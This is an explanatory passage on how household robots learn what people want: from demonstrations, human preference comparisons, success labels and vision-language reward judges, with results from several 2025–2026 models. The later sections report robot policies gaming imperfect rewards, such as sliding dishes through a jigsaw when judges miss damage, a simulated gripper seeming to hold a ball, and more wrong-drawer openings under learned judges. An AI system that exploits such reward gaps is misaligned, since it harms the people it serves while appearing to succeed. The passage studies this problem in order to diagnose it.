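Someone who says "clear the table" could want any of several things. An ideal listener would use Bayes' rule to combine how common each wish is in homes like this one with how likely someone with that wish is to say these words. A neural network doesn't calculate this explicitly, but it can learn to approximate both quantities by training on what many people have written and done. The numbers in the table below are invented.

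| What the person might want | How common the wish is | Chance of saying "clear the table" | Belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes to the kitchen, jigsaw stays | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Dishes to the kitchen, jigsaw moves to another surface | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Dishes to the kitchen, jigsaw goes back in its box | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| Everything goes in the bin | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

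The robot can tell from general knowledge that the glass almost certainly doesn't belong in the bin, so nobody has to write a rule against throwing it away. But that knowledge hardly helps it decide what to do with the jigsaw. It assigns a probability of 0.51 to leaving the puzzle alone and 0.49 to moving it or packing it up. More recordings would improve its estimate of what families usually do, but they wouldn't reveal that this family slides its jigsaw onto the piano.

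The family can tell the robot about the piano once, and the robot can store the answer. Knowing whether Tom has finished his drink is harder, because that answer applies to only one evening.

Recordings from many households also contain conflicting habits. If the jigsaw ends up in different places in two recordings captioned "clear the table", the caption doesn't indicate which behaviour the network should predict. To address this, Physical Intelligence, the company that made π0, trained its later model π0.7 on more detailed prompts, with fuller descriptions, information about the strategy in each recording, and *subgoal images*, which show how the scene should look at a later point. The model can then learn each habit as the response to a different prompt, and it can learn from clumsy recordings without becoming clumsy itself. A person or another model still has to choose the prompt that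 suits this family.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

A language model given one question with its answer can often answer another question in the same way, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the input is called *in-context learning*. In August 2026, two companies reported that their robots could pick up tasks this way from demonstrations.

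Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second memory. A person performs a task with a pair of handheld grippers that record video and movement. The 3- to 12-second recording goes into the memory along with the robot's current sensor readings, and the model predicts the robot's next actions. The robot's success rate averaged 59% across ten tasks, including opening jars, working zips and taking money out of wallets, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Generalist does not give the number of trials.

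The average rose to 83% when Generalist used about 50 demonstrations of each task, or five minutes of recording, to make ten updates that changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist describes this quick adaptation as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows" than to ordinary training. If that is right, the demonstrations mainly help the model select from behaviour it has already learned from other people. This should work well for opening a jar, which people do much the same way everywhere, and less well for a custom peculiar to one household.

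Unlike GEN-1.5, the model described in Skild AI's *Introducing S1* was built specifically to learn in context. In each training example, a demonstration is the only indication of what the task is. The demonstration may come from a different room, camera angle or body than the movements the network must predict, so the network has to learn what the two have in common. In training, the network therefore already learns a lot about which differences don't matter from the choice of which recordings count as the same task.

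In Wessling (2026), *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said, "You just add a video of a human doing something in the prompt." From one video each, S1 attempted to pot a plant, cook pancakes, make pour-over coffee and assemble a kit. It had not trained on any of these tasks, which took up to ten minutes. For the plant, the robot began work 11 minutes after someone started recording the video.

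S1 scored 66% on Skild's benchmark of unseen tasks. This is the average success rate for individual steps, and a person intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that the score doesn't show how often S1 could finish a whole job without help. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success, the robot would complete five steps in a row 13% of the time. The true figure could be higher if the failures cluster in a few difficult tasks, but Skild reports neither that figure nor the number of trials.

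S1 still saves a lot of teaching time. Skild estimates that a version working from verbal instructions would need about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's score from one video. The Rundown AI estimates that those demonstrations would take 50 to 100 hours of steering a robot. With 2,000 demonstrations, the version using verbal instructions reached 86%.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a world action model presented in November 2026, also learns from very few demonstrations, but it adjusts its weights for each task. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that its average success rate over 50 tasks was 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. According to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, the five demonstrations require less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training takes about half an hour on one graphics card.

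NVIDIA also reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once with no demonstration, though its average success rate in that condition was 40%.

### Showing and telling

Skild AI argues that a demonstration specifies a task better than a sentence does, because an instruction "can admit many valid executions" and a demonstration shows which one is meant. There may also be no short way to describe an unfamiliar movement or a long new sequence of familiar ones. Generalist similarly says that showing how to press two Lego bricks together is far easier than describing it.

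Skild compared demonstrations with instructions by training policies on the same data with nearly identical networks, some prompted with a demonstration and others with an instruction. On unseen tasks, with 100,000 hours of training data, the policies scored 66% with demonstrations and 9% with instructions. On tasks in the training data, instructions led by 53% to 43% with 1,000 hours of data. Demonstrations overtook them as the data grew, but their advantage remained moderate.

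On unseen tasks, the video supplies the movement as well as the goal, so the large gap there doesn't measure how clearly each prompt conveys what a person wants. A robot that hears "flip the pancake" may identify the right pancake and the right result but not know how to move the spatula. Familiar tasks allow a fairer comparison because the robot has already learned the necessary movements, and on those tasks the choice of prompt mattered much less.

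A demonstration is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show which of its features matter. A video might show a father sliding the jigsaw onto the piano and then carrying out the plates. Jigsaws may always go on the piano in this house, but he could equally have wanted any free surface, or somewhere the cat can't reach. He also may not care whether the jigsaw or the plates go first. The video fits all these explanations, as one would expect from the results on inferring objectives from behaviour.

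The robot has to use what it learned in pretraining to fill in whatever an instruction or demonstration leaves out, as the makers' own examples show. Generalist lightly trained GEN-1.5 to put a block in a bowl, then covered the bowl with a piece of paper. The robot moved the paper away, and sometimes put it back afterwards. Models trained only to place a single block in a single bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category. Most people would be glad of how the robot handled the paper. The sorting is more doubtful, because nobody had asked for it, and a person who wanted all the blocks in one bowl would have to start again.

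S1 made similar guesses. After watching someone fill a glass with juice, it topped up a glass that was already nearly full. After seeing a plant watered from a watering can, it used a cup of water when that was all it had. Skild concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as a goal and not as a movement to copy, but another of the company's tests suggests the movement matters too. S1 performed well when objects had been moved or replaced with similar ones, but its success fell significantly when the new layout required it to perform half its actions with the opposite arm from the one used in the demonstration.

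In one of Skild's demonstrations, the person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but S1 did the same step with a controlled movement. That was surely what the person wanted, though the robot couldn't have inferred it from the video alone. It presumably relied on having learned how people usually handle eggs. Relying on what people usually do could also lead a robot to "correct" a genuine but rare preference.

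Suppose a family scrapes its leftovers into a bucket for its hens. The robot has learned from ordinary kitchens and starts with a probability of 0.02 that anyone wants this, and otherwise assumes that the leftovers belong in the bin. Each explanation gives 2 points to the action it favours and none to the other, and the person is noisily rational with β = 1. The robot's belief then changes as follows:

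| Demonstrations with the bucket | Belief that the family wants the leftovers in the bucket |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.89 |

After one demonstration, the robot should still think it more likely that the person made a mistake than that they acted deliberately. Telling the robot "the scraps are for the hens" works better than showing it, because the sentence makes a mistake an unlikely explanation. The sentence also gives a reason, which the robot can apply to potato peelings even if it has never seen anyone scrape them into the bucket.

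The best prompt for many household tasks is therefore probably a demonstration with a sentence of explanation. GEN-1.5 and π0.7 both accept language alongside other kinds of input. A person who shows the robot the piano can add "so the cat can't get at it" to explain the purpose, which is unclear from the video alone. If the person didn't realise the purpose was unclear, the robot would have to ask.

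### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training" with its latest model, Helix 2.5. The chores were tidying toys in a living room, making a bed and folding towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

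腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore and nobody had to intervene for safety. This strict standard makes Helix 2.5's 56% more informative about unsupervised work than S1's 66%.

As a control, Figure trained a second model with the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but without first training it on Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour. That model succeeded in only 9% of trials. Since everything else was the same, the difference is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot work in places it has never been.

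But the robots had already learned these chores. Figure had trained a separate policy for each one on recordings from other places. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) points out that "zero-shot", Figure's term for the test, refers to the new homes and objects.

Figure had also decided what each chore meant. Tidying the living room meant putting all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, and making the bed meant pulling the pillows and the corners of the duvet up to the top third of the bed and leaving it flat. The same definitions applied in all 30 homes, whatever the usual residents might have preferred. If a child had spent the afternoon laying out a toy farm on the rug, putting every animal in the basket would have counted as a success.

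The makers of GEN-1.5, S1 and GR00T 2 likewise chose their own test tasks and criteria. The scores measure how often robots completed tasks that somebody else had already defined. This is a sensible way to measure skill, which a robot needs however well it understands its owners, but the scores give little evidence of whether a robot would notice that the farm was still in use.

A clear definition of success also makes a robot easier to improve. NVIDIA put a reasoning model in charge of GR00T 2 to plan the work, check progress and handle problems such as dropped parts. The robot assembled each of three toys in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with the reasoning model, compared with 71 to 84 with GR00T 2 alone. The reasoning model could compare the assembly with a known finished state, which a family's half-played game doesn't have.

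### The human data behind pretraining

A robot that learns from a single video has usually had a lot of earlier help from people. *RDT2*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an instruction-following model trained on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations recorded with a handheld device. According to AI Directory, GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, drew on more than half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable pincers.

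GR00T 2's data consist of about 403,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of people steering robots. The total of 436,500 hours equals about 218 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. An earlier version, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April 2026, used just over 20,000 hours of human video, so the amount grew about twentyfold in seven months. Figure's collection, Index, was growing even faster in September 2026, adding about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day.

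Some of these hours aren't supervision in the ordinary sense, because someone who wears a camera while washing up isn't watching a robot and may have needed to wash up anyway. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes plans to record everyday human behaviour in homes belonging to Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units. But somebody also has to prepare the recordings, and Skild says it spends three dollars checking the quality of its data for every dollar it spends collecting it.

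The hours needed per task can nevertheless become small if they are shared among enough robots and tasks. If people taught a million tasks to robots running GR00T 2, its 436,500 hours would come to about 26 minutes per task. Engineers would then need far less data for each new task than if every robot started from nothing. Figure used half as much task data for Helix 2.5 as for its previous model, which achieved a similar success rate only in a place where Figure had already collected recordings.

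High reliability still takes more teaching. Generalist's *GEN-1* reported an average success rate of 99% on simple tasks, with an hour of robot data for each. The GEN-1.5 tests used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a 59% success rate from a few seconds of demonstration would not be enough for a robot that handles the family's glasses.

Pretraining has therefore greatly reduced the supervision a robot needs while it learns a task, but has done less to reduce the need to check its work. Helix 2.5 failed in 183 of its 420 trials. A family whose robot failed this often would have to check every room to see which chores it had finished, and would still have to tell it where to put the jigsaw.

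## Practice judged by people

Someone who couldn't steer a robot arm well enough to clear a table can still tell whether the robot has cleared it properly. People can therefore teach a robot without supplying the movements themselves. The robot practises, a person judges its attempts, and training makes the behaviour that produced the better attempts more likely.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with modern neural networks. They wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, and they mentioned cleaning a table as a task with no obvious reward function. Their method runs three processes at once:

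1. The robot practises, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The reward comes from a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts what the person would approve of.
2. Software selects pairs of clips from the robot's attempts, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

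The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the totals predict the person's choice:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(total for A) ÷ (exp(total for A) + exp(total for B)).

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose clip A shows a plate passing well above the jigsaw, clip B shows it scraping across the pieces, and the totals are 10 and 0. The formula predicts that the person will almost certainly choose A. If they press the wrong button, training will distort the reward model to fit that one mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption raises the predicted chance of choosing B from about 0.00005 to 0.05, which reduces the training penalty for that choice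 (the negative logarithm of its probability) from about 10 to 3.

Contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. In the best-known example, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward function for the backflip took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, so they knew exactly what they were looking for.

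The simulated robot needed about 70 hours of experience to learn the backflip, but the simulator ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would have needed about 70 hours of real time, and someone to pick it up whenever it fell.

People also have to keep judging while the robot learns. Christiano and colleagues tested this with software standing in for the human judge. When the software compared only clips from the beginning of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Early clips don't include the situations a better player reaches, so comparing them gives little information about those situations.

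### From one label to thousands of lessons

Starting from random movements is impractical for a physical robot, so recent methods start with a pretrained policy that already succeeds some of the time. People then need only label each finished attempt a success or a failure. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a vision-language-action model at Physical Intelligence. The model learned first from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then from demonstrations of the task it would practise. The researchers then repeated a cycle of practice and retraining, which they called RECAP.

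The robot attempts the task, and people label the outcome a success or a failure. A fixed rule turns the label into a reward. The robot loses one point for every step before the last. On the last step it loses nothing if it succeeded, but receives a large penalty if it failed. The rule therefore favours success first and speed second, and it is the same for making coffee and folding shirts.

A second network, called the value function, takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how much reward the robot will collect from that moment to the end of the attempt. In a successful attempt, that reward is minus the number of steps left. The network learns from all the attempts so far, so it can estimate how well an attempt is going at each moment even though people judged only the outcomes. Its prediction drops when the robot fumbles.

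**The advantage.** Software then measures whether each action went better or worse than expected:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after them − value before them.

Fifty steps take one second. The table below uses invented numbers to apply the formula to a robot that estimates it will need another 1,000 steps to clear a table.

| What happens in the next second | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
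|---|---|---|---|
| The robot picks up two plates at once | −1,000 | −900 | −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50 |
| It works at its usual pace | −1,000 | −950 | −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0 |
| It drops a fork | −1,000 | −1,200 | −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250 |

**Conditioning on the advantage.** The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, including the bad ones, but its input also contains the phrase "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counted as positive. When the robot works, the phrase is always "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that tended to go better than expected. The failed attempts still help because they teach the policy what to associate with "Advantage: negative".

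In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong. The software marks every correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that experts correct well, which is doubtful given the evidence on corrections. But Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find by itself. They note that taking over disrupts the robot's work and can't improve subtle qualities such as its overall speed.

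### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues measured *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, before and after the robots practised.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by 50% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Doubled |
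| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 in one round | 429 | More than doubled |

The failure rate also roughly halved on the varied laundry and the espresso, but throughput on the boxes fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

Folding T-shirts and shorts gives the clearest evidence that a robot can improve from judgements alone, because nobody corrected the robot during practice. However, it already succeeded at this task most of the time, so most of the improvement was in speed. The people labelling the attempts only checked whether the robot had finished properly within 200 seconds. The engineers introduced the preference for finishing sooner through a rule that deducted a point for every step.

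Other developers have adopted the method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.5M*, added a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. Their system beat their own version of RECAP by about 30 percentage points on packing boxes and making espresso. The robot still depends on success labels because they kept the same reward rule. Experts also still correct it during practice.

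### Teaching a robot which way the collar goes

Amin and colleagues also used practice to teach a robot a stricter standard for folding a shirt. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the existing policy often folded it incorrectly. An attempt counted as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

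The reward rule contained nothing about collars, so the requirement came entirely from the criterion for success. If the researchers had wanted the collar facing down, they could have kept the same rule and training and labelled the attempts differently. Outcome labels can therefore specify a task as well as make a robot more skilful.

It isn't clear how much the labels achieved on their own. According to the paper's main text, the robot learned without corrections or additional demonstrations, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment and about 1,000 without.

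Labels also work only if the robot sometimes does the right thing. If it had left the collar facing down every time, people would have labelled every attempt a failure, and the robot could not have learned from those labels to leave the collar facing up. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores little and relies on chance variation in its behaviour and on people's corrections to find new solutions.

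The number of attempts is a serious obstacle for a family with its own customs. A family that clears its table once a day would need more than three years to judge 1,200 attempts. A company can collect them much faster and share the resulting policy with all its customers, but the policy will follow the company's idea of a clear table.

Amin and colleagues say their system isn't fully autonomous and still relies on "human labeling and effort for reward feedback, interventions, and episode resets". The resets alone are a lot of work, because someone has to unfold the shirt or flatten the box before the robot can try again.

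### Practice across 96 robots

Robots that share a policy can also learn from one another's practice. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues trained robots in fleets of up to 96 on five tabletop tasks.

People did a lot of teaching before this practice began, first demonstrating each task and then correcting the robots using HG-DAgger. For phone packaging, in which the robot puts a phone and its accessories into a box and closes it, the researchers list 978 successful attempts from the correction stage. A person was in control for 58% of the recorded time.

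In the next stage, the robots practised without human demonstrations or corrections. Operators labelled each attempt a success or a failure and reset the scene. The robots learned by copying only their own successes, but the failures helped determine which successes they trained on most.

When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments when the camera images and joint positions were similar. It selects the ten best matches and adds a second on either side of each, so that training uses those actions more often. If one robot lets the lid of the phone box topple, the shared policy is trained more often on moments when robots placed the lid correctly.

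Each short sequence of actions has a priority, which determines how often training uses it. After every failure that produces a match, the software updates the priority:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + the fraction of the sequence that lies within a match.

Each sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely within a match after each of three failures, its priority rises to 3.0. The priority of a sequence with no matches drops to 0.34 over the same three failures, so training uses the matched sequence almost nine times as often. The factor of 0.88 gradually reduces the influence of older failures.

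With 16 robots, this selection raised the policy's success rate at phone packaging from 79.2% to 86.7%. Training on all of the policy's successes equally lowered the rate to 64.2%.

The table below shows success rates with the largest fleet used for each task. Each figure comes from 120 trials. The trained policies ran on two robots that hadn't contributed to the training data. For comparison, six people steered robots through the same tasks.

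| Task | Robots practising | People steering | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 82.5% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 75.0% | 79.2% | 98.3% |

After practice, the robots did better than their human operators on every task. One of the six operators managed to package the phone in only 5 of 20 trials, but could presumably have recognised a properly packed box. A judge doesn't need to be able to do the task, whereas a robot that copies a demonstrator is usually limited by the demonstrator's skill.

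### More robots, but not more correctors

Yu and colleagues also tested corrections and labelled practice with different numbers of robots. Each robot collected data for a fixed time, so larger fleets produced more data. The table below shows success rates on the three tasks where corrections stopped helping much or made things worse. A dash means they did not report a result for that fleet size.

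| Task | Method | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | 32 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | Corrections | 59.2% | 59.2% | – | – |
| Phone charging | Labelled practice | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Assembling a stool | Corrections | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Assembling a stool | Labelled practice | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | Corrections | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% | – |
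| Phone packaging | Labelled practice | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% |

Labelled practice kept improving phone packaging in larger fleets, to 95.0% with 64 robots and 98.3% with 96. Results from corrections levelled off on two tasks and got worse on the stool when the fleet grew from 8 robots to 16. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to monitor so many robots closely enough.

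The comparison favours labelled practice because it began with policies that people had already improved through corrections. Corrections also kept helping with flowers and clothes up to eight robots, the largest fleet tested for them. The results therefore show that a robot can keep improving after people stop correcting it, if there is enough practice to learn from, but not that labels can replace corrections from the beginning. With only four robots, practice reduced success at phone packaging from 79.2% to 50.8%, perhaps because such a small fleet produced too few useful successes.

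Labelling still took a lot of work. In just under seven hours of operation one day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute, and an operator labelled each one. Operators also watched for safety problems and reset the scenes. On average, only 65 robots were moving at any time. Faults accounted for 1.3% of robot time, so the robots probably spent much of their remaining idle time waiting for resets.

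### How much a success label can specify

One of the fleet's instructions was "Charge the phone." At the start of each trial, a charging cable was connected to the phone, but the charger wasn't plugged in. To succeed, the robot had to plug the charger into a power strip, disconnect the cable from the phone and put the phone on its box. A robot that left the phone charging would have failed. In this experiment, the criterion for success determined what the robot learned, whatever the instruction meant in ordinary English.

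Outcome labels are worth treating as specifications because they take little effort to collect and one reward rule works for many tasks. They can also cover conditions that nobody thought to write down, which a written reward cannot. A mother who finds jigsaw pieces all over the floor will label the attempt a failure, even if no engineer considered jigsaws.

However, this protection depends on what the judge sees. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalties for excessive joint force from their simulated tasks, because a person watching a video can't see those forces. For the simulated gripper that only appeared to be holding a ball, they added thick white lines to the picture so people could judge depth. This worked, but they could do it only because somebody had noticed the trick.

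If a judge misses damage, practice can make a robot more destructive. Suppose the robot can clear the table in 300 seconds by carrying the dishes around the jigsaw, or in 120 seconds by sliding them through it. At 50 steps a second, it loses about 15,000 points on the careful route and about 6,000 on the destructive one. The table below assumes that the robot loses another 30,000 points for a failure, and that the judge labels an attempt a failure only after noticing the damaged jigsaw.

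| Share of damaged jigsaws the judge notices | Average reward, through the jigsaw | Average reward, around it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,000 | −15,000 |
| 20% | −12,000 | −15,000 |
| 50% | −21,000 | −15,000 |

The destructive route scores better unless the judge notices at least 30% of the damaged jigsaws. The judge can therefore miss some of the damage and still teach the robot to be careful, especially if failures are penalized heavily. But a judge who checks only whether the plates reached the kitchen will label both routes successful, and the robot will learn to prefer the faster one.

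A label also doesn't record why an attempt failed. The raters in the π∗0.6 study judged several aspects of each attempt, but the researchers combined these judgments into one success label. If a robot breaks a plate and disturbs the jigsaw, and the attempt is only labelled a failure, the robot needs other attempts to learn that each was a mistake. A correction or a sentence of feedback could identify the problem immediately.

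One remedy is to tell judges what to look for. Yu and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for scoring their final tests. The robot failed if it moved the vase more than two centimetres while arranging flowers, or poked the table while assembling the stool. A person can apply such rules without a sensor that detects when something is knocked over. But a checklist can leave things out, just as a written objective can. A hired judge might ignore a damaged jigsaw that a member of the family would notice.

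Even a family member can't judge everything from the result. Suppose the robot takes Tom's half-full glass to the kitchen and pours the drink away while he is out of the room. His mother sees a clear table and an undamaged jigsaw, and labels the attempt a success. The robot has already recorded the attempt as a good example by the time Tom comes back for his drink.

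## Letting a model judge in a person's place

In the 96-robot experiment, an operator labelled 9,834 attempts in one day. A model that could label the recordings the same way would remove most of that work. The usual candidate is a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text. After pretraining on web data, it can often detect whether a drawer is open without training on robot data.

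### How a vision-language model becomes a reward model

The simplest way is to give the model the instruction and some frames from the attempt, and ask whether the robot succeeded. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a recent judge of this kind. It receives ten evenly spaced frames, plus the last frame from any extra cameras. Software then reads the numbers z that the network gives to the answers "true" and "false" and turns them into a probability. Apart from two tiny corrections, the formula is

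P(success) = exp(z for true ÷ T) ÷ (exp(z for true ÷ T) + exp(z for false ÷ T)).

Chen set T, which controls how extreme the probabilities are, to 0.9 after comparing the probabilities with known outcomes. If z is 2 for "true" and 0 for "false", the probability of success is then 0.90.

A probability is more useful than a plain yes or no. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge was too optimistic when asked for a yes or no, and therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. In a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts, this greatly reduced the number of failures judged to be successes.

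General models can give robots very poor feedback without further training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on such a model's judgments. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task because the model kept classifying attempts as successful too early. Researchers therefore usually train the model on robot attempts with known outcomes.

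### Making failures out of successes

A judge needs to learn from failures, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful recordings in two ways. One was to keep the video and change the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. The other was to keep the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot seemed to stop partway. Language models wrote the new instructions and rejected examples whose scores didn't fit.

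The scores run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). A 4 means that the robot missed one minor requirement, and the written guidance describes what may count as minor. For example, the robot can still score 4 if the right object ends up in the right place but the cloth that belonged under it is gone. A judge trained on these scores therefore also learns someone's opinion about which requirements are minor.

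Removing the manufactured failures from the training data raised the average error of the smaller of two judges from 0.845 to 1.450 points, even though the data still included real failures from another source.

Lee and colleagues then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores a person had checked. Their larger judge, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.665 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. No model did well on every group of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one group and 1.491 on another.

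They also tested whether a more accurate judge produces a better robot. In three simulated tasks, they trained policies using judges of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between the judge's accuracy and the policy's later performance. Tests on a real arm, with 20 trials for each reported figure, fitted this pattern.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
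|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Some of the mistakes were easy for a person to spot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling, apparently because that is what usually happens next.

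### Robometer

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model estimates the robot's progress at each frame and the probability that the robot has succeeded. It can also pick the better of two attempts.

Progress is easy to define for a demonstration, where it rises evenly from 0 to 1. Progress in a failed attempt is unclear, but the judge can still learn that a successful attempt at the same task is better. Liang and colleagues created more comparisons by playing part of a recording backwards, to represent a robot undoing its progress. They also paired recordings with instructions for other tasks and set the progress for those pairs to zero.

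On recordings from unfamiliar scenes, the comparisons raised the judge's score for ranking attempts from 0.31 with progress alone to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.64 when training also included failed attempts.

With Robometer as the judge, a real robot arm improved from 20% to 85% success on a simple task in at most 45 minutes of practice, and people only had to reset the scene. With the smaller RoboReward model as the judge, the arm reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer seemed not to have this problem.

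### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* that it had not. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The robot succeeded if it opened the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres. If it failed and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, they recorded a *wrong-object failure*. The simulator measured the drawers directly, so these results didn't depend on any judge.

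The original policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it with different rewards, using 5,040 practice attempts per run, and tested each copy from the same 512 starting points. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
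|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With the true measure of completion, success rose and wrong-object failures stayed about the same, changing by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. With either judge, the robot got better at opening the right drawer and also opened the wrong one more often.

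Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt as soon as the judge's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate collection of drawer attempts, this test passed 89% of the failures involving the wrong object as successes, but only 73% of the actual successes.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a physical arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the original policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, in the same order. Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with true completion (95% interval about 4 to 25), which is good evidence that the problem carries over to real robots but only a rough estimate of its size.

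### Why the usual checks missed it

Developers commonly trust a reward model if it can tell successes from failures and the robot's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The usual measure for the first check is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. On the original policy's attempts, Robometer achieved 0.850. But of the 424 failures, only 72 involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognise. Robometer scored 0.914 at telling successes from them, but only 0.539 at telling successes from wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

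(72 ÷ 424) × 0.539 + (352 ÷ 424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues scored the same kind of recordings again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every type of attempt scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 average for attempts that opened the top drawer. Robometer could recognise a drawer being opened, but it made little use of the words specifying which one. Luo and colleagues suggest training judges on examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

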